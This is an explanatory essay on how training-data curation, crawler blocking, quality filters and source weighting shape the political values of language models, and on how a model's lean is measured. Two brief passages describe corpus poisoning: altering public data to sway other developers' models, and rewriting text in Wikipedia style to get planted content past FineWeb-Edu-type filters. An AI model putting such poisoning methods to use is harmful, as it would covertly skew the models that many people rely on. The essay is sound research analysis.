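# Training-data curation as a source of power over the values of language models

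## Training text, later training and the claim about hidden power

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, called its corpus, which is mostly web pages but also includes computer code, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles. The developer then trains the model further to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Training-data curation means deciding which documents enter the corpus and in what proportion. It includes collecting, filtering, weighting and rewriting text, and adding text produced for the purpose.

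People ask AI assistants political and moral questions, and the answers can favour one side. One explanation is that the slant comes from the training text, and so from whoever assembled it. If so, curation is a form of power over what a great many people read, somewhat like control of schoolbooks. A rival explanation is that developers add or remove the slant during later training. Judging between the two requires knowing what each stage of training does.

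### One question through the stages of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies how models' opinions shift during later training. Its running example is the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer splits the corpus into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody marks any opinion as right or wrong. The training text includes sentences much like the immigration question in newspaper columns, forum arguments and opinion surveys, and the model learns how each kind of document tends to continue.

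The result is a base model, which continues a document rather than answering questions. Given the question about immigration, it might produce an angry forum reply or the next item in a survey, depending on what the text so far resembles. Bhatia and colleagues added the cue "Response:" after each question so that their base models would treat it as something to answer. A base model can express many positions, in proportions that partly follow its training corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the spread of behaviours, good and bad, that a base model draws on when someone asks it to act as a particular character. The paper studies whether AI systems behave safely, but the idea also applies to politics. When a base model is asked to speak as a helpful AI assistant, it predicts from the corpus what such a character would say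 on immigration.

Midtraining is the last part of pretraining and uses a smaller, more selected body of text. It makes up the final tenth in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, which is a common figure, though practice varies a good deal. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models with all their training data, used 100 billion tokens of midtraining after up to 5.9 trillion of ordinary pretraining, or under two per cent of the total. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity followed by 5 trillion chosen for quality, so the second part is a quarter of the total. Developers use midtraining mostly to improve mathematics, code and factual knowledge, and immigration policy comes in only as a by-product, if at all.

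Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions paired with good answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of each answer given its instruction. The calculation is similar to the one in pretraining, but the text now takes the form of a conversation with an assistant. The model can learn to set out both sides of a contested policy or to argue for one side, such as open borders, depending on which the example answers do.

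In the next stage, preference optimisation, the model gets two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In a widely used version, direct preference optimisation, the algorithm measures how far the probability of each answer has moved since the stage began, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The model therefore learns from the difference between the two answers. If both favour more immigration and one is simply better written, the model learns about good writing and next to nothing about immigration. Many developers finish with further reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success, often on mathematics or code, where a program can check the result.

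Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion, which would take a person more than thirty thousand years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. One of the assistants built on Olmo 3 used 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for preference optimisation. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for matching a model's output to its training text, gives token counts for an earlier model, OLMo 2 32B: 4,575 billion for pretraining, 34 billion for midtraining and 1.6 billion, or about one token in 2,900, for all of post-training.

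That ratio does not directly measure influence. Only a small part of a general web corpus concerns immigration. Even less of it shows an AI assistant answering a question about immigration, which a post-training example can do.

The stages also overlap, because the corpora used for pretraining and midtraining can include material in the form used for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put example instructions and answers into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. NVIDIA mixed SFT-style material into the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the new data it released with the model include multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with worked reasoning generated by another company's model.

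### What "values" means for a language model

Bhatia and colleagues separate value-laden questions, which call for a judgement about what ought to happen, from factual ones. "What is the current immigration rate?" is factual. The question about closing the gates is value-laden, and any answer to it expresses support for immigration, opposition to it or neutrality. (An answer of "yes" counts as opposition because the stance is towards immigration, not towards closing the gates.) A single answer is weak evidence of a model's values, because a model generates text partly by chance and may reply differently the next time. Bhatia and colleagues therefore define a model's value on a topic as an average over many prompts and answers, expressed as three numbers that add up to one. A model with 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutrality and 0.1 for opposition has a value in favour of immigration in their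 sense.

A model's priorities also count as values, even if it never states them. For example, a model may regularly put economic growth ahead of climate action when a question sets one against the other. A model's lean is the overall direction of its many stances, usually on a scale from left to right.

"Values" here describes a pattern in a model's output and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. People can likewise discuss a newspaper's values without settling what its editors privately feel. Neutrality is also part of the pattern. An assistant that always replies that reasonable people disagree has a measurable disposition, and somebody may have trained it to respond that way.

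### The claim and three tests for it

The worry about curation is older than ChatGPT. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) states that a corpus is a sample of the speech of certain people, who have their own values, and that the purpose of training on it is to produce a system that carries their view of the world. So no corpus is neutral by default, because even a developer who uses the web unfiltered has selected the people who write most on it.

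Later writers turned from the text to the people who choose it. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) draws on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison between the small group of AI engineers who choose sources and the religious authorities who once decided which writings belonged in the canon. It criticizes the process for lacking transparency and accountability. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI alignment techniques, argues that filtering lets a developer suppress chosen content, and that anyone who alters publicly available data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight, Yang and colleagues point out that training data come out of a social and political setting, so part of the power may lie with whoever controls what gets published.

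These are different accusations against different people, and the phrase "hidden power over values" conflates them. A model must meet at least three conditions for the phrase to apply to it.

The first is persistence, meaning that the text's effect on the model's values has to last through all later training. A slant in the base model that disappears in post-training gives nobody power over the public, because the public talks to the post-trained assistant. A simple check, in principle, is to train two models on corpora that differ in their treatment of immigration, give both the same post-training, and ask both whether immigration should be stopped. If the answers match, the difference between the corpora did not matter for that question, however one-sided either corpus was.

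Even if the answers differ, whoever selected the text may have had little discretion. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, and Ettinger and colleagues say that the Olmo 3 pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes. If ten teams started from that archive, each tried to build the most capable model it could, and all ended up with the same lean on immigration, the lean would come from the web and from their shared idea of good training text. Replacing the head of any one team would not change it. So the discretion test depends on what a different selector would have produced under the same commercial and technical pressures.

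Some selectors clearly do pick a viewpoint. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) gives two examples: Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, whose corpus the Māori community governs as *taonga*, a treasure, and European projects that frame their data around a European viewpoint. It also warns that the viewpoint a curator intends can differ from the one a corpus enacts. It calls the corpus a strong determinant of how a model operates, but concedes that the effects of a specific corpus are not always clear. A person who can change a model's values but cannot predict the direction of the change has influence, but hardly the kind of control that the comparison with a religious canon suggests.

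The remaining test is concealment, meaning whether the choice is hidden from the people it affects and whether they can do anything about it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) separates disclosure of training data into whether the developer states the data's size and its mix of languages and subject areas, whether a third party can get direct access, and whether the description is detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the corpus. These distinctions matter because a developer could publish the size, languages and subject areas in full without revealing whose writing on immigration was included. Openness also does not by itself give anyone a way to object. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 corpus, but a reader who finds its coverage of immigration unfair cannot make the institute change it.

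A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a corpus might be fully published and still have a strong and deliberate effect. It is also possible that a secret corpus has no lasting effect, in which case the secrecy may still be objectionable, but for another reason.

### Two opposed starting views

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a name to the view that pretraining settles most things. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. On this view, the assistant is already in the base model, and a small set of examples is enough to bring it out. The paper tested this by fine-tuning a base model from Meta on just 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference optimisation.

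The hypothesis does not cover values, and people who cite it in arguments about politics often overlook this. Zhou and colleagues tested which answers people preferred, not which political side the answers took. Applying their hypothesis to political lean requires a further premise, that models acquire stances together with knowledge, and later refinements do not supply it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" were too vague to settle later disputes about the hypothesis. They measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. In these terms, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes that program very short for many difficult tasks. Their tasks are mathematical reasoning, translation and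 following instructions.

Put that way, the hypothesis is consistent with the opposite conclusion about values. Choosing between support, neutral and oppose takes less than two bits of information, so a model could get everything it knows about immigration from its corpus and still get its stance from a handful of examples in later training.

Tice and colleagues make a better argument for the importance of the corpus. They object to the common assumption that pretraining yields a "relatively neutral substrate" for later stages to shape. They argue that pretraining takes up most of the computation and data, so tendencies that a model acquires there may be hard to overwrite. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, agree that alignment "does not begin from a blank slate". They add that many groups build on a published model whose pretraining data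 those groups can neither see nor change, and so inherit whatever tendencies it has.

The opposing view is about as old as the slogan. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) grants that models mirror their training text on value-laden topics, but argues that further training and prompting still give developers a good degree of control, so a finished product need not express an average of the values on the web. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) takes a strong version of this position on geopolitical bias, which it attributes mainly to post-training. Each view could be right about different topics, and only experiments that follow models through both initial training and post-training can show which view holds for which topics.

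Text selection still matters once post-training begins, though the second view is sometimes taken to mean that it doesn't. Somebody selects the post-training text too. Even LIMA's 1,000 examples include 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice, for which the researchers wrote partial or full refusals, and deciding what an assistant should refuse is a decision about values. Sencar and colleagues made such decisions openly. Over about a year, seven experts assembled some 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They chose the questions as well as the answers, keeping only prompts to which at least one existing model had given a reply they judged unacceptable.

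Curation and fine-tuning are therefore poorly framed as alternatives, since both involve people deciding what a model should learn from. In practice, they differ largely in scale and visibility. Seven experts can discuss 2,800 examples one by one, but no group of people can read trillions of tokens, so programs have to do most of the selecting. The origins of a smaller dataset can still be hard to trace. For the SFT stage of the Olmo 3 assistant, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with answers from its GPT-4.1. In many of the preference pairs, the "better" answer is simply the one from a large model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the "worse" one is from a much smaller model in the same family. Decisions at OpenAI and Alibaba, including decisions about their unpublished corpora, may therefore have influenced what the assistant says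 about closing the gates.

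## Who decides what goes into a training corpus

Suppose a small-town newspaper publishes a column on its website arguing that the country should stop admitting immigrants. About ten choices determine whether that column is used to pretrain a language model. The newspaper's owner makes one of them. Engineers who will never read the column make most of the others, each by setting a rule or a number that applies to billions of pages.

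### Permission to collect the page

A website's owner can post a small file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, that may fetch its pages. OpenAI gathers training text with a crawler named GPTBot, and Common Crawl uses one named CCBot. The file is only a request. Its rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to the internet standard quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). The main AI crawlers seem to comply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed the file. They also note that when a user asks a chatbot to open a page, the page's text enters the conversation, and a company that trains on conversations may collect it there even if the site disallows GPTBot.

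Some publishers now refuse every crawler they have not approved. Reuters and Time were doing so by June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), and the Wall Street Journal by November (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). In 2025 the Journal, Le Monde and the Washington Post admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a standard signal for opting out of training, but publishers would still depend on the companies to honour it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

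The share of site owners who block AI crawlers varies widely by type of site. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and could read the crawler rules of 6,368. Of those, 16.8 per cent blocked GPTBot and 17.8 per cent blocked CCBot. AnswerIndex had first published figures of 25.2 and 26.1 per cent because it counted sites whose rules it could not access as blocking all crawlers. Mehri and colleagues found that only 3.2 per cent of the startups they sampled blocked any training crawler. News publishers block crawlers far more often. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about three quarters of the publishers sampled had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

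Refusals also differ by politics, though the size of the difference depends on who labels the outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the files of 3,668 news outlets graded for slant and accuracy by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 58.0 per cent of outlets rated neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 per cent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. Outlets with high marks for factual reporting also blocked it more often than those with low marks (55.4 per cent compared with 3.7 per cent). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise found that rules against AI crawlers were less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites.

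Taken alone, the ratings suggest that OpenAI's recent crawls hold too much from the right and too little from the centre. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted some 15,200 web domains by audience, using the party registration of Twitter users who had shared links to them. On that measure, there is almost no gap between left and right. Domains with a strongly Democratic audience blocked GPTBot in 7.3 per cent of cases, those with a strongly Republican audience in 7.0 per cent and those in between in 18.5 per cent. The two measures cover different sites, since the second includes much more than news, but both support the claim that sites in the middle block crawlers more often than those on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, there was almost no such difference in the blocking of Common Crawl.

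The effect of blocking crawlers on training corpora looks modest so far. FineWeb is a large English corpus that the company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that the share of its text from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025, but they do not claim that blocking caused the rise. Blocking a crawler also does not remove the text it has already collected. In FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of the same corpus, over a fifth of the text gathered before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025.

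### Common Crawl and the first cleaning

If the owner lets CCBot in, the column may enter Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008, but each crawl covers only a fraction of the web and may miss it. The organisation says it aims to leave the collection uncurated, so it leaves nearly all judgement about content to the developers who download it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that filtered Common Crawl text made up over 80 per cent of the corpora for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. They compared a sample of one recent crawl with the million most visited websites and found a similar spread of topics and languages, except that the crawl had less adult material and more German.

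A web archive stores pages as code, so a program has to extract the readable text and discard menus, adverts and scripts. The developer chooses that program and usually adds its own filtering rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules for C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 model. They drop any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark or has fewer than three words, and any page with fewer than five sentences. These rules would keep the text of a newspaper column but would probably remove its headline, a table of immigration figures and much modern poetry.

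The next step is language detection. A program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer discards pages below a chosen cut-off, which was 0.5 for Llama and 0.99 for C4. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten common filters on a sample page from each of 10.3 million websites, using the sites' "about" pages to infer who ran them and from where. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Sometimes it mistook English for another language because of the names of people, products and places, and sometimes the page did mix languages. Pages from Asia still scored lowest when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

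C4's developers removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex", so a single mention of sex trafficking was enough to remove a whole page. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step and got 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion, so the list had removed about a fifth of the text. When they grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. The rest included pages on medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

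In the audit's best-known finding, the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 6.2 per cent of those in the English that the audit calls white-aligned. The classifier that Dodge and colleagues used to identify dialects was trained on tweets, and it now looks less reliable than it did. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had marked as African American English. Among the texts with the classifier's highest scores, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42 per cent is therefore probably web clutter, and the true gap between the removal rates for people's ordinary writing in the two dialects is unknown.

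Developers block whole websites as well. The makers of the multilingual corpus OSCAR used a list of about 3.7 million entries to mark adult sites. Schools use the same list to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), both people and automated tools add to the list, and one man, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

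### GPT-3's quality filter, step by step

All of this removes less than the quality filter does. The classic example is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes its steps. Developers have since moved on to other designs, but the logic is easiest to see in this one.

The team chose Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as examples of good text. It then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to distinguish these examples from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gives each word or short run of words a weight, which is positive if it is more common in the good examples and negative if it is more common in the ordinary pages. It adds up the weights for a page to get a total s, then converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), that the page belongs with the good examples.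 The team scored the Common Crawl pages this way and kept those with higher scores much more often.

The classifier treated "quality" as resemblance to a chosen set of reference texts, so the only judgement about quality was the choice of that set. Nobody labelled individual pages as well or badly written. Filtering and the removal of duplicates together reduced the Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) says the classifier discarded about 98.7 per cent of the data, but that figure is the entire reduction, including the duplicates.

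OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's voters in effect chose the pages, though presumably few of them knew it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 71 per cent of Reddit's users were men, 59 per cent were under 30, and 43 per cent called themselves liberal, against 19 per cent conservative. OpenAI never released the corpus, so the paper examines an open copy, in which 1 per cent of the web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times were at the top. For GPT-3, OpenAI used the Reddit-linked pages as part of the standard that other web pages had to match.

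### Whose writing scored highly

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing such a filter would keep. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, training it to distinguish 80 million words each of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The copy sorted unseen text correctly about 92 per cent of the time. They then collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 US high school newspapers, because they needed the same kind of writing by people from many places. They used each school's address to look up the wealth, education and politics of its area.

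The filter's scores depended heavily on subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Sport added 25 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A chatty interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a news item about the footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. A column on immigration would probably have scored high, whichever side it took.

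They averaged the article scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed. Articles scored higher if they came from bigger schools, from towns rather than the countryside, and from areas with more expensive houses and more graduates. Each effect was small. The average score rose by one point for every 17 percentage points more graduates in an area, or for each doubling of house prices. The effects add up for a school that is rural, poor and small, but together the factors explain only 14 per cent of the variation in average scores between schools.

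In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues added each county's 2016 Republican vote share to their analysis. A higher Republican share was clearly associated with a lower score, by about 1.1 points for every ten points of the vote. House prices and rural location then stopped being significant, because all three are correlated. The team thought wealth and geography were a more plausible cause than the politics of the students' parents, so they left the vote out of their main model. That seems reasonable, but if conservative areas produce text that scores lower, for whatever reason, the finished corpus will contain somewhat less of it.

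They also compared the filter with older standards of quality. Articles from news sites with good and bad records for accuracy got statistically indistinguishable scores, and a piece claiming that Germany was starving the unvaccinated scored 0.93. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' (0.12). The filter's scores varied far more with the essay question. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while answers about whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

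School newspapers are an odd sample, as the team says, and the schools all used the same website template. No one tested whether two articles written in a similar style but expressing opposing opinions get different scores. The study does show that a filter with no political instructions can still select text by place and class, and that its designers had not documented this.

### Filters that copy another model's judgement

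Many current filters judge pages using a written prompt instead of a collection of good example text. In the standard example, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face wrote a prompt asking for a score from 0 to 5 for a page's educational value, with points for meeting set criteria. Meta's Llama-3-70B model used the prompt to score about half a million snippets. Running so large a model on the whole web would cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a far smaller one to imitate its scores and used it to grade everything else. FineWeb-Edu kept pages that scored 3 or more. Since 2022, these pages have made up roughly a tenth of FineWeb's text.

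NVIDIA used the same approach for its Nemotron-CC corpus, with other models as raters. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French models, describes a prompt for rating pages low, medium or high on criteria such as grammar and suitability for an audience. The small model trained to copy those ratings reached an accuracy score (F1) of about 75 per cent, so its ratings often differed from the originals.

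The open corpus DCLM stayed closer to GPT-3's method. Its makers scored web pages against examples of good text and kept everything above a set percentile. They experimented mostly with which examples to use. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that some were forum questions paired with the answer users had voted highest, provided it had a score of at least 5, so forum votes were still helping to define good text several model generations after GPT-2.

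A filter meant to select educational text may in practice reward a Wikipedia-like style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and two of NVIDIA's. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages failed originally but passed after rewriting. That is a lot when only about a tenth of the text passes at all, and anyone trying to plant text in other people's corpora could use this kind of rewriting to get more of it past the filters.

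Some of the rise may be deserved, since a tidy rewrite may be more educational than a messy original. But when Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave master's students the FineWeb-Edu prompt and 100 pages to rate, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the Llama model's. The gap on typical pages may be smaller, because the researchers had picked pages on which rewriting moved the score most. At least some of the filter's leniency seems to come from the Llama model whose ratings it was trained on.

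### What the audits of quality filters found

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, including several quality filters, and their main finding is that the quality filters select by topic. When only the top-scoring tenth of all pages was kept, a filter trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 32 per cent of pages from news and media sites, three times the average. A filter trained on Wikipedia kept the largest share of pages from universities and research. When only the bottom tenth was dropped, a GPT-3-style filter removed a third of the pages belonging to home inspectors. One of the language detectors gave unusually high scores to the sites of Christians and missionaries, another unplanned effect.

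The researchers expected organisations' polished writing to score higher than that of private individuals, but found the reverse across all the filters. Contrary to the usual account, they also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. Two filters that both used Wikipedia as their model of good text ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38), because one compared word counts and the other measured how predictable the text was. An engineer would see the choice between them as a technical matter, but it would change what the corpus contained.

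Deas and colleagues ran sixteen filters for language, toxicity and quality over web texts classed as African American or white mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English texts lower scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text. The white mainstream English texts were also about 50% longer on average, and longer texts tend to score higher, so length may account for part of the difference.

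Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American English open corpora contain. The share was 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. The classifier's errors affect these figures too, but a two-hundredfold gap between corpora from the same archive is hard to explain without the filtering. They still suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Most of the sixteen filters scored transcripts of natural speech higher than lyrics or tweets, but very few such transcripts are online.

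*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compares the sizes of these effects by counting how many mentions of named people each filter removed from samples of Common Crawl. C4's word list removed 2.3 per cent of the mentions of Western men and 4.2 per cent of those of Western women. Toxic-language detectors removed less than 1 per cent. A quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6 per cent of the mentions of Western men and 33.1 per cent of those of Western women. Public argument about filtering mostly concerns offensive content, but filters with a neutral-sounding purpose account for most of the removals.

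### Duplicates, weights and machine-written text

Suppose the column has passed every filter and two hundred other newspapers also carried it. Developers remove near-identical copies to avoid wasting training on them and to keep the model from memorising them. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, both within and across sources. The column then appears only once in the corpus, which no longer shows that two hundred other editors thought it worth printing. Developers decide which texts count as copies when they define "near-identical".

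The developer also sets how often the model reads each source. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the full recipe:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first set | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second set | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
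| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, a sentence from Wikipedia was used nearly eight times as often as one from the filtered web crawl. Pages linked from Reddit made up under 4 per cent of the available text but over a fifth of the text used in training. OpenAI said it weighted the sources this way because it viewed some as higher in quality. Such decisions are expensive to undo once training has begun. When the team found that a bug had left some test questions in the corpus, it decided against retraining because of the cost.

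The column may also be paraphrased before the model trains on it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention that Nemotron-CC used a model to paraphrase pages in Wikipedia style after filtering. The paraphrase may keep the facts, but an angry column about closing the gates would presumably be calmer, and its wording would come from the paraphrasing model and the engineer who wrote its instructions.

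Fully synthetic text has no original page, so the developer chooses the subject, the prompt and the model that writes the answer, as NVIDIA did with its questions about moral scenarios. This gives the developer more control over each sentence than any other step does. Some machine-written text also gets in by accident. Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website, and Dodge and colleagues found that over a tenth of the corpus's patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of the English text in those patents is probably machine translation.

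### How many people decide

Nobody seems to have counted the people who set the rules for selecting training data, but the published evidence suggests there are few of them. The paper that introduced FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu has eight authors. It uses one prompt to define educational value and a single-digit score as the pass mark. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used filters of this general type. The three filters they tested come from two organisations but all build on the same small language model, so even separate teams do not select data fully independently.

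These few people may not have much discretion. Deas and colleagues observe that most researchers define good data as data that produces high scores on standard tests, such as academic exam questions. An engineer whose filter lowers those scores will have to replace it. This pushes different teams towards similar corpora, and corpora built with different recipes do lean in the same political direction.

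The pressure has a limit, though, because exams in chemistry or law give selectors no reason to prefer columns for open borders over equally well-written columns against them. A selector who cared about the balance of political views could probably change it a fair amount without lowering test scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti urge developers to adjust their sampling to make up for the moderate sites that have withdrawn. Doing so would require deciding what the right balance is, a question most filter designers have so far not asked.

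Outsiders often cannot tell how the training data for a closed model was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 papers and technical reports on language models and their training data. Developers in the years around C4 often published their filters and sometimes the removed text. Later reports mostly give a few general sentences, and Google's account of harm filtering for its Gemma models is one paragraph long. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the companies may still have done it. Except where disclosure laws now require a summary, a company can withhold its reference texts, prompts, pass marks and source weights, and the names of the people who chose them.

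## How to measure the political lean of a model and of its corpus

A quality filter can unintentionally change the balance of political views in a corpus. To find out whether it did, and whether the model ended up with the same balance, a researcher has to measure both the model's answers and its training text. Most research so far has focused on the answers, because anyone can put questions to a model. But a model asked whether the country should stop admitting immigrants may take a side or decline to, depending on how the researcher asks.

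### Why forced choices and open questions disagree

Many studies give models a political questionnaire written for people, often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. The respondent rates each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the site returns two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Large assistants usually score as left and libertarian.

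The site keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. The reconstruction shows that a model can ignore the statements and still appear to hold a political position. If it always picks the first option, it scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, which looks clearly authoritarian. If it answers at random, it scores about zero on both, which looks moderate.

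A forced choice also rules out answering that there are arguments on both sides, as many assistants otherwise would. In *The Neutral Mask*, a study mainly of the partisan signal inside a model, Tam (2026) avoided this constraint by giving 84 unfinished sentences to the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. Tam found the assistant's text balanced on every political prompt, and suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from their format.

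A forced-choice questionnaire could make a model appear to hold a firm conviction that a user would not see. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no on closing the gates, and gives "no" a probability of 55 per cent and "yes" 45. If the researcher records only the more likely option, the model will appear to oppose closing the gates every time. The same model, free to write what it likes, might set out both positions every time.

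*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) made a similar complaint. It reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that most forced models to comply with the test's format. Models answered differently when not forced, and differently again in open-ended settings. In defence of the test, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean the same way on a range of instruments. This gives some support to the Political Compass in particular, but it doesn't answer Tam's objection if the other instruments also force a choice.

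Studies with freer formats are better evidence, and most of them still find the lean. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each of the 62 statements, and another model judged how far each essay agreed with its statement. Most models came out economically left and socially liberal by default, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the economic centre. *It's the humans, not the data* let seven models explain their reasoning on geopolitical questions before they had to choose A or B, and six of them leaned the same way as in the original forced-choice format. When Debevc and colleagues let models write an answer before picking an option, the scores moved further left, if anything, though only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough to compare.

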